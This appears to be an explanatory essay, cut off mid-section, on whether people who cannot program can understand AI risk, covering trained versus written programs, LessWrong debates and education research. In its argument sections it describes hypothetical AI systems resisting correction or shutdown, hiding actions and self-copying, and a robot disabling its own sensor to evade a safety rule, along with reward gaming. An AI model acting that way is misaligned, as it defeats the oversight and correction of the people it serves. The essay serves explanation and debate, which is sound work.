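# Whether people who cannot program can understand AI risk, and how metaphor and technical vocabulary shape public understanding of AI

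## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction and any similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity are also called existential risks. The worry is as old as computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It now comes before legislators, journalists and voters, many of whom have never written code.

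Two questions about public understanding of AI are in dispute. The first is what a person must know to judge an argument about AI risk. Some people who worry about AI think this includes knowing how to program, and others disagree. The second is how much the words used to describe AI change what people believe, and whether they help anyone understand it. Someone who cannot examine an AI system has to rely on descriptions of it, and one writer may call the system a tool where another calls it an alien.

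### The basic argument for AI risk

Suppose developers build a system that is very good at bringing about results in the world. They want it to pursue a certain goal, but their methods cannot reliably instil exactly that goal, and the system ends up pursuing a different one. If the system is weak, somebody notices the problem and corrects it. But a highly capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent correction, because it cannot reach that goal once somebody has switched it off or altered it. If it can hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers or acquire money and equipment, its makers may be unable to stop it. Nothing then protects whatever its goal leaves out, including human lives, even if the system hates no one.

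Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intended. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success which of the two it had learned.

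Experts disagree about whether failures like the one involving the misplaced coin could lead to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: the system must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them against human intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. Some experts think that AI systems will never develop these capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider human extinction a plausible outcome. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on evidence from systems available up to mid-2025. Their verdict concerns the quality of the evidence and does not refute the theoretical argument.

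### A program and a trained model

One step in the argument is that developers cannot simply put in the goal they want, which sounds odd to anyone used to ordinary computers. The reason is the difference between a program and a trained model. A program is a set of instructions that people write and a computer carries out step by step. A trained model's behaviour comes from numbers that a procedure has adjusted automatically using data. Junk email filters come in both kinds and are small enough to show in full.

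A spam filter can be a written rule, such as *if the message contains the word "click", put it in the spam folder.* In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham found that this rule would catch 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly block 1.2% of legitimate mail. He says most programmers start by writing rules like this, and he spent about six months on them himself. The statistical filter he ended up with missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones.

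A filter of the trained kind can be simpler than Graham's. The one below uses three words and invented numbers. Each word has a weight:

- "click": 2.0
- "free": 1.5
- "meeting": −2.5

The filter adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in a message. If the total is 3.0 or more, the message goes to the spam folder.

| Message | Total | Written rule | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Click here for your free prize" | 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5 | spam | spam |
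| "Click to join the meeting, lunch is free" | 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 | spam | keep |
| "Your free prize is waiting" | 1.5 | keep | keep |

A training procedure set those weights. Suppose that "click" once had a weight of 1.0 and "free" a weight of 0.5. The first prize message then scored 1.5 and reached the inbox, where the owner marked it as spam. When the filter misses spam, the procedure adds 0.5 to the weight of every listed word in the message, so the two weights rose to 1.5 and 1.0. The message now scored 2.5, which was still too low to block it. When it arrived again and the owner marked it again, a second correction raised the weights to 2.0 and 1.5, the values in the list. The weight for "meeting" did not change, because the word is not in the message. When the filter blocks something the owner wanted, the procedure subtracts instead. People wrote the training procedure and the few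 lines of code that add up each message's score, but they did not write the weights that determine which messages get through.

Anyone who reads the written rule knows what it will do with every possible message and can make a fair guess at what its author intended. To learn how often the word appears in real spam, they would also need a collection of emails like Graham's. But if the rule blocks a colleague's invitation, they can see why, and a programmer can add an exception.

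A reader can also use the three weights to work out the verdict on any message by hand. The weights show that "meeting" counts in a message's favour, but not why. Perhaps the owner works in an office with many meetings, or perhaps a few unusual messages lowered the weight. The explanation lies in the training examples, which are not stored in the weights.

The filter is also harder to repair. Suppose a friend writes "Click for free tickets". The message scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. Lowering the weight of "click" to 1.0 reduces the score to 2.5 and lets the message through, but the prize message also drops to 2.5 and gets through. There is no faulty line to correct, because the weight of "click" affects the score of every message that contains the word. A programmer could put a written exception for that friend in front of the filter. This would work, but it would leave the weights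 unchanged.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have far more adjustable numbers, called parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) puts the count in the billions or even trillions. Researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and let training change them. Each number in the toy filter belongs to a word, but a large model spreads information across many numbers. Bengio and colleagues explain that this is why researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Doing the calculations by hand, which is possible in principle, would produce the output without explaining it.

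Researchers do know some things about these systems. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that they know language models are trained to predict upcoming words from the words before them, and that for some models they also know the training data. A 2024 essay, *AI Is Not Software*, goes furthest in separating the two kinds of system. It argues that a model produces output from numbers "no human has directly chosen, or even seen", so the word "software" misleads people about how a model fails and how it might be fixed. Several readers replied that a model still needs software to run, and that it is more accurate to say some familiar expectations about software don't hold for it. They seem to be right about the wording, since even the toy filter contains ordinary code. But the essay's practical point still holds, because someone who expects a programmer to find the bad line and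 fix it has the wrong picture of a trained model.

### Three levels of understanding

People who disagree about whether a non-programmer can "understand" AI risk often mean different things by the word. In the least demanding sense, it means being able to repeat a claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them, and humanity dies out. A person can retell this story accurately without being able to explain why such an intelligent machine would act this way.

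To follow and test the argument, a reader also has to find the assumptions behind the story and ask what happens if one of them is false. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, does this in a few paragraphs. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" implies that an intelligent agent will tend to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources whenever doing so helps with its final goal. He also assumes that researchers will soon build a machine far better than humans in virtually every domain. Mitchell objects to the orthogonality thesis. She argues that human intelligence is inseparable from a person's goals, values and social surroundings, and that nothing in psychology or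 neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence to which someone could add a goal.

A reader who follows the argument can judge how much the objection would weaken it. If Mitchell is right, it becomes hard to believe in a genius machine that takes a crude instruction literally. But a machine could still develop goals its makers did not want, just as the coin agent learned to "go to that spot" without anyone giving it that goal.

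That reasoning required no code, but it did require knowing that training can produce behaviour nobody specified. Much of the dispute over programming is about whether a person can learn such facts from an explanation and then use them reliably, or whether they need first-hand experience of machines going wrong.

Building a system is a separate skill. It means choosing data, writing the training procedure, running it and dealing with what goes wrong. Someone who can do this is well placed to notice false statements about how models work. But a competent engineer could train a spam filter without having heard of the orthogonality thesis, and could not then test an argument that depends on it.

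### Comprehension and concern

Comprehension here means being able to explain an argument, draw correct inferences from it and spot where it could fail. Concern means how likely or serious a person says the risk is. The two are easy to confuse because people who explain AI risk usually hope to increase both.

An audience might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% before a lecture and at 20% after it. The organiser then knows that people are more worried, but not why. Some may have followed every step of the argument, while others may have trusted the speaker's credentials or reacted to a frightening film clip. One may have gone home convinced that a malicious programmer has hidden an instruction to kill inside a chatbot. That listener's concern has risen as much as anyone's, but it rests on a mistake, and it suggests a remedy (find the instruction and delete it) that is not available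 for a trained model.

Concern may also fall as comprehension grows. Someone vaguely afraid of killer robots might read Mitchell's column, see which assumption she attacks, agree with her and worry less. Experts who know the argument thoroughly disagree about it, so a person's level of worry doesn't show whether they have understood it.

An examiner can test comprehension by asking questions that have right and wrong answers. For example, the examiner could describe the coin agent's training and ask where the agent will go if the coin is somewhere else, ask whether the basic argument still works for a machine that feels no hostility, or ask for an assumption the paper-clip story depends on. Asking people to rate their worry from one to ten doesn't test comprehension, because no rating is correct or incorrect.

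### Metaphor, analogy, framing and anthropomorphic language

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another. TechSpot reports that Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes language models as effectively grown rather than built. Trott, who has used a version of this metaphor himself and has mixed feelings about it, observes that any metaphor highlights some features of its subject and obscures others. "Grown" highlights the fact that nobody set the parameters by hand, but it makes it easier to forget that a company chose the data and the training objective and decided when to stop training.

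In an argument by analogy, a writer goes further and concludes that something is true of AI because it is true of a thing that AI is said to resemble. For example, one reader replied to *AI Is Not Software* that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry. Chemical processes run the body, but thinking about chemistry seldom helps explain why a person did something. The reader argued that thinking about code will likewise seldom explain why an AI system did something. This conclusion could be false, and a critic can ask whether people and AI systems are alike in the respect that matters.

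Framing means presenting the same subject with different words or a different emphasis, which may change how people judge it. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, AI systems are "just algorithms conceived and implemented by humans". Another description is that a model is a mass of numbers that no human chose. Both could introduce the same chatbot, and both are partly true, since people wrote the training procedure but not the parameters. A newcomer who hears only the first description will probably expect someone to be in charge of the details.

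A single phrase can be used in more than one of these ways. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) discusses a proposal to treat AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet. This framing presents AI as something familiar. The comparison becomes an argument by analogy when someone concludes that societies will learn to live with AI because they learned to live with electricity.

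Anthropomorphic language is wording that gives a system human traits, as when people write that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Technical authors use it too, often with their own definitions. Bengio and colleagues list "deception" among the capabilities that could contribute to a loss of control, and define it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A note under the list limits the definitions to a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. A reader who misses the note will probably take "deception" in its everyday sense and picture a machine that knows the truth and means to hide it. "Goal", in the basic argument for AI risk, is easy to misread in the same way. Its everyday meaning is something a person wants, but in the argument it means only that a system's actions reliably steer towards some result.

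## The argument that one must be able to program

In 2014 some users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued that nobody can judge AI risk without knowing how to program. They were commenting on Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which warned against asking an AI to search all possible futures for the one that people would rate highest. The search would select the future that most impressed whoever inspected it, and that future might be terrible in every respect the inspection missed. A sceptic impatient with such scenarios asked in the comments what a person must know to grasp the truth about AI risks.

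One commenter answered that the minimum was "a grasp of computer programming and CS" (computer science), meaning ordinary programming, "not even AI". Another called the ability to program "probably not sufficient" but "definitely necessary". This commenter's reason was that programming teaches mental skills people cannot get any other way, not that AI systems run on code. Programmers who are confused, or who treat two ideas as one, find out quickly because the program goes wrong. The commenter added that the sceptic's own writing showed he had not yet mastered these basics.

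Suppose someone writes a program that sends each customer of an online shop a parcel and an invoice. It works until a man orders a present for a friend and the friend receives the bill. The programmer now sees that "customer" can mean the person who pays or the person who gets the goods, a distinction two managers could miss even after discussing the shop for months.

The word "goal" can hide the same kind of confusion in discussions of AI. In the coin experiment, "the agent's goal is to get the coin" may mean that the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin, or that the agent's actions steer towards getting it. Anyone who confuses these meanings will conclude that a system trained to be helpful must have helpfulness as its goal, and will miss the central worry about AI risk.

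Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

1. To judge an argument about AI risk, a person needs certain habits of thought, such as noticing confusion and keeping apart ideas that look alike.
2. Programming teaches these habits, because a program built on a muddled idea soon fails.
3. Nothing else teaches them.
4. People without the habits imagine a "ghost in the machine", a listener inside the computer who will understand what its makers meant.

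This is supposed to show that people who cannot program cannot judge AI risk. The idea of the ghost comes from an older essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), and it explains what goes wrong when someone without the habits that programming teaches thinks about AI. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing else teaches those habits. If engineering or mathematics does, an engineer or mathematician who has never written code may have everything the argument requires.

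### Whether programming teaches the habits

The sceptic could program a little. He had written a simple web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, and had solved some of the puzzles on the Project Euler website. He asked whether this counted as a grasp of programming. Another commenter asked about the biggest project he had designed and written himself, and said that a program of 100 lines tests only the mechanics. At 1,000 lines the programmer has to divide a problem into parts, at 10,000 to select the right concepts, and at 50,000 to add, split and discard concepts across a large design.

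This makes the requirement much stricter, because the skill that seems most useful for thinking about AI risk, choosing and separating concepts, appears only in the larger projects. An introductory course would not include projects nearly that large. However, the commenter meant the scale as general advice to programmers and was not thinking about AI. Another user warned against taking the numbers literally, since a programmer who is not ready for a 10,000-line project can easily turn it into 50,000 lines.

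The argument may also be circular. The commenter who called programming necessary inferred that the sceptic lacked the habits of clear thinking from what he wrote about AI. If disagreeing about AI is taken as a sign of unclear thinking, no sceptic could count as evidence against the requirement. A fairer test would first measure these habits on a neutral subject, then check whether people who have them reason better about AI.

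Programmers' own reports are mixed. In another LessWrong discussion, one user said that programming had made reductionism (explaining a thing through its simpler parts) "a part of me", because a programmer has to express everything in the limited logical vocabulary that a computer accepts. Another user had gained little of this benefit from programming until they began to practise debugging deliberately, and wondered how much of the skill carries over to other subjects when nobody is trying to transfer it. Educational researchers have tested this kind of transfer. In the 2014 thread, a commenter who admired the programmer's attitude suspected that most programmers and engineers do not apply it outside their work.

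Experience with computers doesn't lead people to one view of AI either. A reader of *Ghosts in the Machine* described an argument with his brother, also a programmer, who expected the internet to become sentient before long. The reader snorted, because he could look at the machine code their programs produced and knew that no intelligence would emerge from it. A commenter on a different blog recommended hands-on work with machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself to data, as a cure for excessive expectations. The commenter thought people who tried it would feel directly that a learning system is more like a tube of gunpowder than a way to reach space. Somebody replied with an objection that doesn't depend on having trained a neural network: gunpowder cannot invent a better explosive, but a sufficiently capable neural network might invent a better neural network.

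### Other ways to learn the same habits

The claim that nothing else teaches these habits drew the most criticism in 2014. One critic called it a "high priesthood" claim, meaning that people should be suspicious when members of a profession say that only they have a special power of thought. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since surgeons really can do things that other people can't. The critic's better argument was that programming had become widespread only about 30 years earlier, so if it were the only source of some mental skill, that skill must have been very rare before then. Defenders of the claim would need to say which skill that was.

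One LessWrong user, jimrandomh, has come close to accepting this consequence. He suggested that there may really have been fewer rational thinkers before programming existed, because programming forces people to notice that their picture of a problem is wrong, form a new one and test it, all within a short time. Someone replying in the discussion recalled a more moderate version, in which mathematical proof was the best training before computers but was slower and gave less clear feedback. This version makes programming the better training, but not the only one.

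Another participant in the 2014 thread proposed that the valuable thing was "reductionist humility", the understanding that nothing in a machine is magic and that when it fails, its builder either specified it wrongly or misunderstood how it works. The hard part is to accept this emotionally and stop suspecting that some outside power is working against you. The participant thought that engineers outside software probably had intuitions at least as good, and also mentioned research physicists. Programming was merely the fastest, cheapest and most common way to learn the attitude. Someone else got the same effect from Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs and rejects any step that does not follow.

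A bridge engineer whose model of a load is wrong will also find out, though it takes longer and costs more than rerunning a program. So it is reasonable to say that programming is a convenient way to learn to think precisely. That may be a good reason to recommend it to a student with a free summer, but it is no reason to dismiss a physicist who has never programmed, or a lawyer who can point to exactly where an argument uses a word in two senses.

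Fast feedback also matters less here than it does in programming. A programmer can run the shop program and see where the bill goes, but nobody can run a similar test of whether a highly capable AI would resist correction and whether humanity would survive. On that question programmers get no more feedback than anyone else. They may bring better habits to it, but they have to apply them without feedback, as the managers did when they failed to notice that "customer" meant two people. In 2014 one critic made a similar point about life in general, arguing that randomness and outside influences dominate almost everything, so habits from programming would seldom be the best ones elsewhere. A defender replied that if this were so, driving a car would be madness. The critic answered that drivers cope because they have learned to deal with other traffic and with not knowing what will happen next,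 which is a kind of training too.

*The Requirements Of AI* (2026), a column on Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, suggests that programming may be no more about writing loops than mathematics is about working out square roots without a calculator. People should probably know how such things work, it argues, but creativity, reasoning and intuition matter more. If that is right, writing code is one way to practise these skills, but they are useful for other reasons.

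### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, often heard the objection that no one could make an AI friendly, because an AI able to edit its own code would remove whatever constraints its makers had put there. He asked where the decision to remove them would come from. The objection assumes that the machine contains both a set of instructions and a being who reads them and decides whether to obey. Yudkowsky replied that there is no such being, because the AI is the program itself.

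He illustrates the mistake with stories from a website called Computer Stupidities. Some students in a programming course wrote English explanations to the computer in their programs' comments, which the computer ignores. When their tutor asked one of them why, the student wondered how else the computer was going to understand. Another beginner had to write a program that adjusted a cookie recipe to the number of people eating. He typed in the recipe, beginning with an instruction to preheat the oven.

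A third student's program was supposed to work out a grocery bill, and it printed nothing but zeros. Its instructions came in this order:

- read the numbers of apples and carrots and their prices
- print the apple total, the carrot total and the overall total
- add the apple total and the carrot total to get the overall total
- multiply apples by their price to get the apple total
- multiply carrots by their price to get the carrot total

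Suppose somebody buys three apples at $2 each and four carrots at $1 each. The program prints the totals for apples, carrots and the whole purchase before it has calculated any of them, so all three are zero. If the printing were moved to the end, the program would show $6 for apples and $4 for carrots but still $0 overall, because it added the two subtotals while both were zero. The student protested that the right solution was logical and that the computer should put the steps in order.

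One of Yudkowsky's readers took the student's side. Some programming languages do let people write such steps in any order, and a spreadsheet calculates a total correctly no matter which cell the user filled in first. So the student was wrong only about what his own language could do. But a spreadsheet can do this only because somebody programmed it to work out which calculations depend on which, not because doing so is sensible.

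Imagining a ghost in the machine can mislead people into hoping that it will see what its makers obviously meant, or fearing that it will throw off its instructions out of a natural wish for freedom. Yudkowsky rejects both expectations, and he points out that telling a computer chip to do whatever it wants produces nothing. His view still allows a machine to do things its programmers could not do themselves. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, chose better moves than the people who programmed it, but it did so by carrying out the code they had written.

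A machine without a ghost in it can still be unsafe. Another reader of the essay imagined a robot with a rule against using much force when it sees a human. The robot can adjust its own vision, so one of its plans for finishing its task is to turn down the sensitivity until it no longer recognises the person in the way and the rule doesn't apply. The robot found this plan by searching for one that satisfied its rules. The reader admitted that the example was contrived, but it shows how a constraint can fail even though nobody programmed the robot to rebel and it has no wish to be free.

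It is hard to tell from Yudkowsky's stories how many people make the mistake, because they come from a website that collects blunders and concern students who had already enrolled in programming courses. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant predicted that a person without programming experience would still imagine ghosts in the machine after a good explanation of modern AI, because this was a typical beginner's error. Another doubted that it was very common, but neither had figures. A commenter in the 2014 thread observed that programmers themselves say that a component "knows" something or "talks to" another component. Programmers know that these words stand for mechanisms, and a non-programmer could presumably learn to use them in the same way.

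*Are there really no ghosts in the machine* (2015) objected that Yudkowsky had ignored machine learning, in which people no longer design the finished system. It also claimed that the best AI comes from imitating human brains, and that since there are ghosts in us, there could well be ghosts in machines. Several readers disputed the comparison. One pointed out that neural networks resemble brains only loosely, despite the name. Another agreed that people understand a program plus the numbers it has learned even less than they understand a program alone, but concluded that if nobody can inspect the result properly, developers should not use machine learning for an AI that has to be safe.

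Yudkowsky's picture does fit a written program better than a trained model, as the objection says. A programmer can usually look for the instruction that caused a strange result, but in a trained model there may be no such instruction. Training doesn't automatically supply a ghost either, though. If a model can tell what people mean, it learned to in training, and the same training may have given it tendencies that nobody intended.

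### The missing technical rebuttal

The sceptic of 2014 had a good reply to the argument that one must be able to program. He said that if he was wrong because he lacked an education, somebody should have been able to refute him with a technical argument he couldn't understand. He had seen only "half-baked science fiction stories" and informal arguments that did not convince him.

A patient who doubts a diagnosis is in the position he describes, because the doctor can point to evidence in a scan that the patient cannot read. But the basic argument for AI risk rests on claims about goals, capability and correction that people state in ordinary language. Evidence for some of these claims is technical, and a layperson may have to take an expert's word for what happened in an experiment. Even so, a critic who thinks a layperson has reasoned badly from the claims should be able to say which step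 went wrong.

The commenter who called programming necessary could answer that the sceptic lacked a skill rather than knowledge. Someone who reasons loosely can know all the relevant facts and still go wrong, and correcting him takes no advanced mathematics. That is true, but it makes the correction easier to give. If the sceptic had confused two concepts, the commenter could have named them.

One exchange in the thread did become technical. It involved Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu and had published interviews about AI risk between 2011 and 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Kruel had argued that an AI designed by intelligent people would either work as intended or be incapable of taking over the world. A commenter asked whether he had read Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who work on mathematical theories of intelligence. Hutter's theory describes an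 ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

An action with a 90% chance of a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of nothing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the agent prefers it to an action that brings a reward of 8 for certain. Effects on bystanders don't change this calculation unless their welfare affects the reward. The commenter's point was that the simplest mathematical agents have nothing in their equations for peace, freedom or happiness, and that researchers looking for general principles of intelligence will find the simplest agents first.

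Kruel answered that he had exchanged emails with both men and doubted that a practical general AI could work this way. Knowing how to program would not have settled the disagreement, because AIXI needs unlimited computation and so nobody can run it. A reader needs some probability theory to follow the mathematics, and then has to judge whether real systems will resemble the ideal one, which is what the two disagreed about.

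The sceptic's complaint has since come from people who build AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend their work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help to destroy the world. They write that they would like to engage with those critics but can find "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that the AI safety community agrees on. A reader replied that many arguments for AI risk are necessarily logical and not empirical. If so, laypeople are better placed than the programming requirement suggests, because they can check whether a conclusion follows without running anything, though they still need somebody to write the argument down in a stable form.

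### Between nothing and everything

The 2025 discussion began when a LessWrong user who was neither a programmer nor a mathematician asked for good material on machine learning. Several people suggested videos and books. One recommended learning Python and linear algebra, the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers, saying these were "the substance". Another said that people become programmers through study and practice, so anyone who thinks programming is a prerequisite can study it. A third could not see what it would mean to teach anything substantive about AI to someone who lacked the basic concepts of programming.

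The user answered that much of the immediate danger came from people who put AI to use without being able to think clearly about it. Doctors, hospital administrators and politicians were not going to learn to code, the user said, and if clear thinking required it, "we were screwed". This argument doesn't prove that such people can understand AI without coding, since an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. But it does mean that a useful answer would tell an adviser who has an hour with a hospital manager what the manager can learn in that time.

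The user then listed what they had learned without being able to program. They were better than co-workers who couldn't program either at predicting what language models would do well or badly. They also knew roughly what happens in some stages of training and could explain some of the reasons a language model differs from other computer programs. They could write instructions for a model and knew about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation begins. Both kinds of instructions are in plain English, so the explanations that the student mistakenly wrote to his computer in Pascal would work well with a chatbot.

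The user complained that other people underestimated how much someone can understand about AI without being able to program. When introducing colleagues to AI research tools, the user explained that such a tool basically predicts how a text continues. Further training shapes what it produces and makes it less likely to make things up, but doesn't eliminate the problem. The user's impression was that colleagues who heard this were more likely to say later that they checked the output, but nobody tested whether they could explain why checking was necessary or had actually started checking more.

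A second example shows both the value and the limits of this middle ground. The user had read that language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise scientific papers, and that newer models did this more than older ones. After learning more about training, the user could suggest that because companies build general-purpose products, training may have favoured what the general public finds helpful over scientific precision. If so, the fault might be quite fixable. Elsewhere in the discussion, the same user blamed efforts to stop models from copying protected text, which force them to rephrase and so introduce small errors. Knowing how training works was enough to produce two plausible hypotheses, but finding out whether either is right would take an experiment, even for a programmer.

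Most of this concerns the use of today's products and has little to do with extinction. But the user also took part in a dispute about AI risk, over whether it is worse for an AI to adopt the wrong goal or to adopt exactly the goal of a selfish organisation. The user argued that a system need not itself oppose human interests if it faithfully serves a company that does. Someone else replied that even a world run for the benefit of one billionaire would contain much of value, while an AI with the wrong goal might leave nothing. To take part, the user had to distinguish the makers' goal from the system's goal, a distinction people blur when they talk carelessly about the coin agent. This one case shows that programming isn't strictly necessary for this sort of reasoning, but not how many other non-programmers could do the same.

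### What people know about software and have to unlearn

A 2025 essay for people outside the field runs counter to the demand that one must be able to program. It argues that what the public has learned about ordinary software misleads them about systems like ChatGPT. After decades of news about computer failures, people understand that bugs can do great harm and that engineers can fix them, even if it is difficult and expensive, and they assume the same is true of these systems. The essay goes through a number of beliefs that are reasonable for software written by programmers but wrong for trained models.

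When an AI model misbehaves, the cause usually lies in its training data, and often in the combined effect of a great many examples, none of them bad on its own. The belief that a fault must come from a mistake in the code is true of written programs, because the code determines what they do. The author estimates that a large program has some hundreds of thousands of lines. FineWeb, a popular collection of training text, contains about 11.25 trillion words, and a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 85,000 years to finish it.

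People also expect that experts can find a bug by reading carefully. With written software, experts can follow the program step by step to the instruction that caused the trouble. If the program is too long for one person, a team can divide it up, because somebody gave each part a job. A trained model doesn't come divided into parts with known jobs. According to the essay, developers rarely try to trace bad behaviour to particular data. They train the model further to counteract it, or start again with more carefully selected data. The author overstates the case in saying that nobody understands where these failures come from, and concedes in a footnote that researchers have a partial understanding, with significant gaps.

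People also expect a bug, once fixed, to stay fixed, which is why they trust old software more than new software and assume that AI will become safe as its makers fix its faults. In the toy spam filter, the friend's message about tickets and the prize message contain the same listed words, so the filter cannot distinguish them. Any change of weights that lets the friend's message through also lets the prize message through. If the owner then reports the prize message as spam, training raises the weights again and the filter blocks the friend's message once more, a cycle that can repeat indefinitely.

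A large model can tell them apart easily, so it doesn't get stuck in this simple way. After retraining it, its developers can check that the bad behaviour has gone from the prompts they test, but they cannot test every prompt, and someone may later find a wording that brings it back. With written software, a programmer can often point to the changed line to explain why a fault cannot recur, rather than relying on examples alone.

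Another belief, that a computer does the same thing every time, is nearly true of a model in a technical sense, since the same numbers applied to the same text give the same result. But adding a question mark or leaving out a capital letter can change the answer, and most companies add some randomness so that replies sound more natural. A user who gets one good answer from a model therefore has less reason to expect another than a user who gets one correct answer from a calculator.

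The last belief on the list is that developers can write down what they want in advance and then build it. For ordinary software, clients and programmers agree on requirements, and the programmers write code to meet them. AI developers can train a model to do narrow things they can test, such as speaking English, but they cannot guarantee that it will follow a general rule, such as never telling a user to commit a crime. Nor do they know in advance everything a model will be able to do. The author says the public often discovers abilities months after a release. So far these have mostly been fun, like working out where a photograph was taken, but nothing ensures that the next one will be harmless.

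Written software is less tidy than this suggests. The author admits to making some sweeping statements that don't hold for programs that run on many computers at once, and jokes that a fixed bug stays fixed only if programmers keep testing for it. Someone who has maintained such a program may have stopped trusting simple fixes long ago.

The essay also gives no evidence that the public holds these beliefs. A reader with only very basic programming knowledge replied that most people they knew had almost no idea how computing works. Those people might have heard that bugs come from mistakes in code, but probably knew little more. Another reader more often met people who felt strongly that humans will always control the planet and that nothing more intelligent could exist. Telling such people that engineers can't patch a model won't make them worried.

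If the essay is right about the beliefs, programmers who have never trained a model are the most likely to hold them firmly, because they have seen those beliefs confirmed at work for years. A course in ordinary programming might therefore leave a newcomer more confident but no better informed about trained models, unless the teacher also explains how they differ from ordinary programs. This is compatible with the view of the 2014 commenter, who wanted people to learn programming for its habits rather than its facts, since someone can be very good at noticing confusion and still start from a false picture of how AI systems work.

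### Whether a machine will know what people mean

Kruel's quarrel with other users in 2014 was partly about this difference. He thought that technology in general was moving towards products that understand their users. Apple, for example, wanted its voice assistant, Siri, to work out what customers expected without their having to learn programming. He found it absurd that products clever enough to take over the world would do so through a stupid misunderstanding. He did not believe that a robot told to earn a college degree would kill everyone and print itself a certificate. To threaten humanity, he argued, software would have to become drastically worse at understanding people while becoming far better at doing things they did not want.

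An opponent said it was "moonshine" that a program could do what people mean without their spelling it out. Programming languages take over routine work, but a person still has to think out precisely what they mean. Another commenter insisted that an AI would need at least some explicit coding of values, though indirect methods, such as learning values from examples, could make this easier. A third pointed out that AI students learn about neural networks and learning algorithms rather than more explicit coding.

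Language models have largely proved Kruel right about understanding. People now give them vague requests in everyday language and often get what they had in mind. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, seemed to understand human values pretty well, and that prominent pessimists should therefore consider the problem easier than they had thought. Kruel's opponent was still partly right, because no machine can discover what a person wants if the person hasn't decided. The writer at Hackaday believed in early 2026 that a human was still more likely than an AI to grasp every unspoken assumption in a request, and would be for the foreseeable future. This opinion is untested, and it concerns mistakes about the finer points of a design, a much less serious failure than killing everyone for a certificate.

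But Kruel's argument also assumes that a system that understands people will do what they want. One of his critics had already denied this with a phrase from a debate about wish-granting genies: the genie will "know, but not care". A confidence trickster can understand his victim's wishes without serving them, and an AI could likewise predict what its users would approve of and still pursue something else, if its training had rewarded something else. If developers train Kruel's robot student by rewarding high marks, it may be able to explain that its owner wanted an education and still copy the answers from the next desk.

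Experience with language models has not settled whether a more capable system would act on what it understands. These models learn a great deal about human wishes from the text they train on, and further training makes them act on those wishes much of the time. But according to the 2025 essay on software beliefs, a developer can show that a model behaves well on a particular set of tests, but cannot promise that it will do so for every prompt. Kruel expected faults to appear in small ways first, as when the robot stepped on someone's toes in the classroom and an engineer had to fix it. That is a reasonable hope for a written program, but an engineer who retrained a robot controlled by a trained model and tested it around a few people would still have to decide how much the test proved.

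## Studies of what programming teaches, and of understanding without practice

The argument that people must be able to program to understand AI risk involves claims about learning, and education researchers were testing similar claims decades before the LessWrong dispute. In the 1980s, many people hoped that programming would teach schoolchildren to think. Pea and Kurland (1984) doubted this early on, but allowed that it might improve skills close to programming.

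### The hidden mind in the programming language

Pea's *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming* (1986) gives better evidence that the mistake in Yudkowsky's stories is common. It describes errors that beginners from primary school to college made whatever programming language they used. Pea suggests that these errors come from a "superbug", a default tendency to act as if a hidden mind somewhere in the language could work out what the beginner meant. This is very close to the ghost in the machine in Yudkowsky's essay, which appeared 22 years later.

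Pea sorts the errors into parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism. A made-up program for an online shop can illustrate all of them. The total starts at zero, and the instructions come in this order:

- if the total is over $50, print "free delivery"
- read the price of the order and add it to the total

A customer orders something for $80, and the program prints nothing, because it checked the total while the total was still zero. A beginner who expected the message may have thought the first line keeps checking the total while the second line runs (parallelism). Another may have thought the program was trying to reward big orders and would look ahead to see whether this was one (intentionality). A third may leave out the instruction that resets the total for the next customer, because it seems so obvious that they think the program already includes it (egocentrism).

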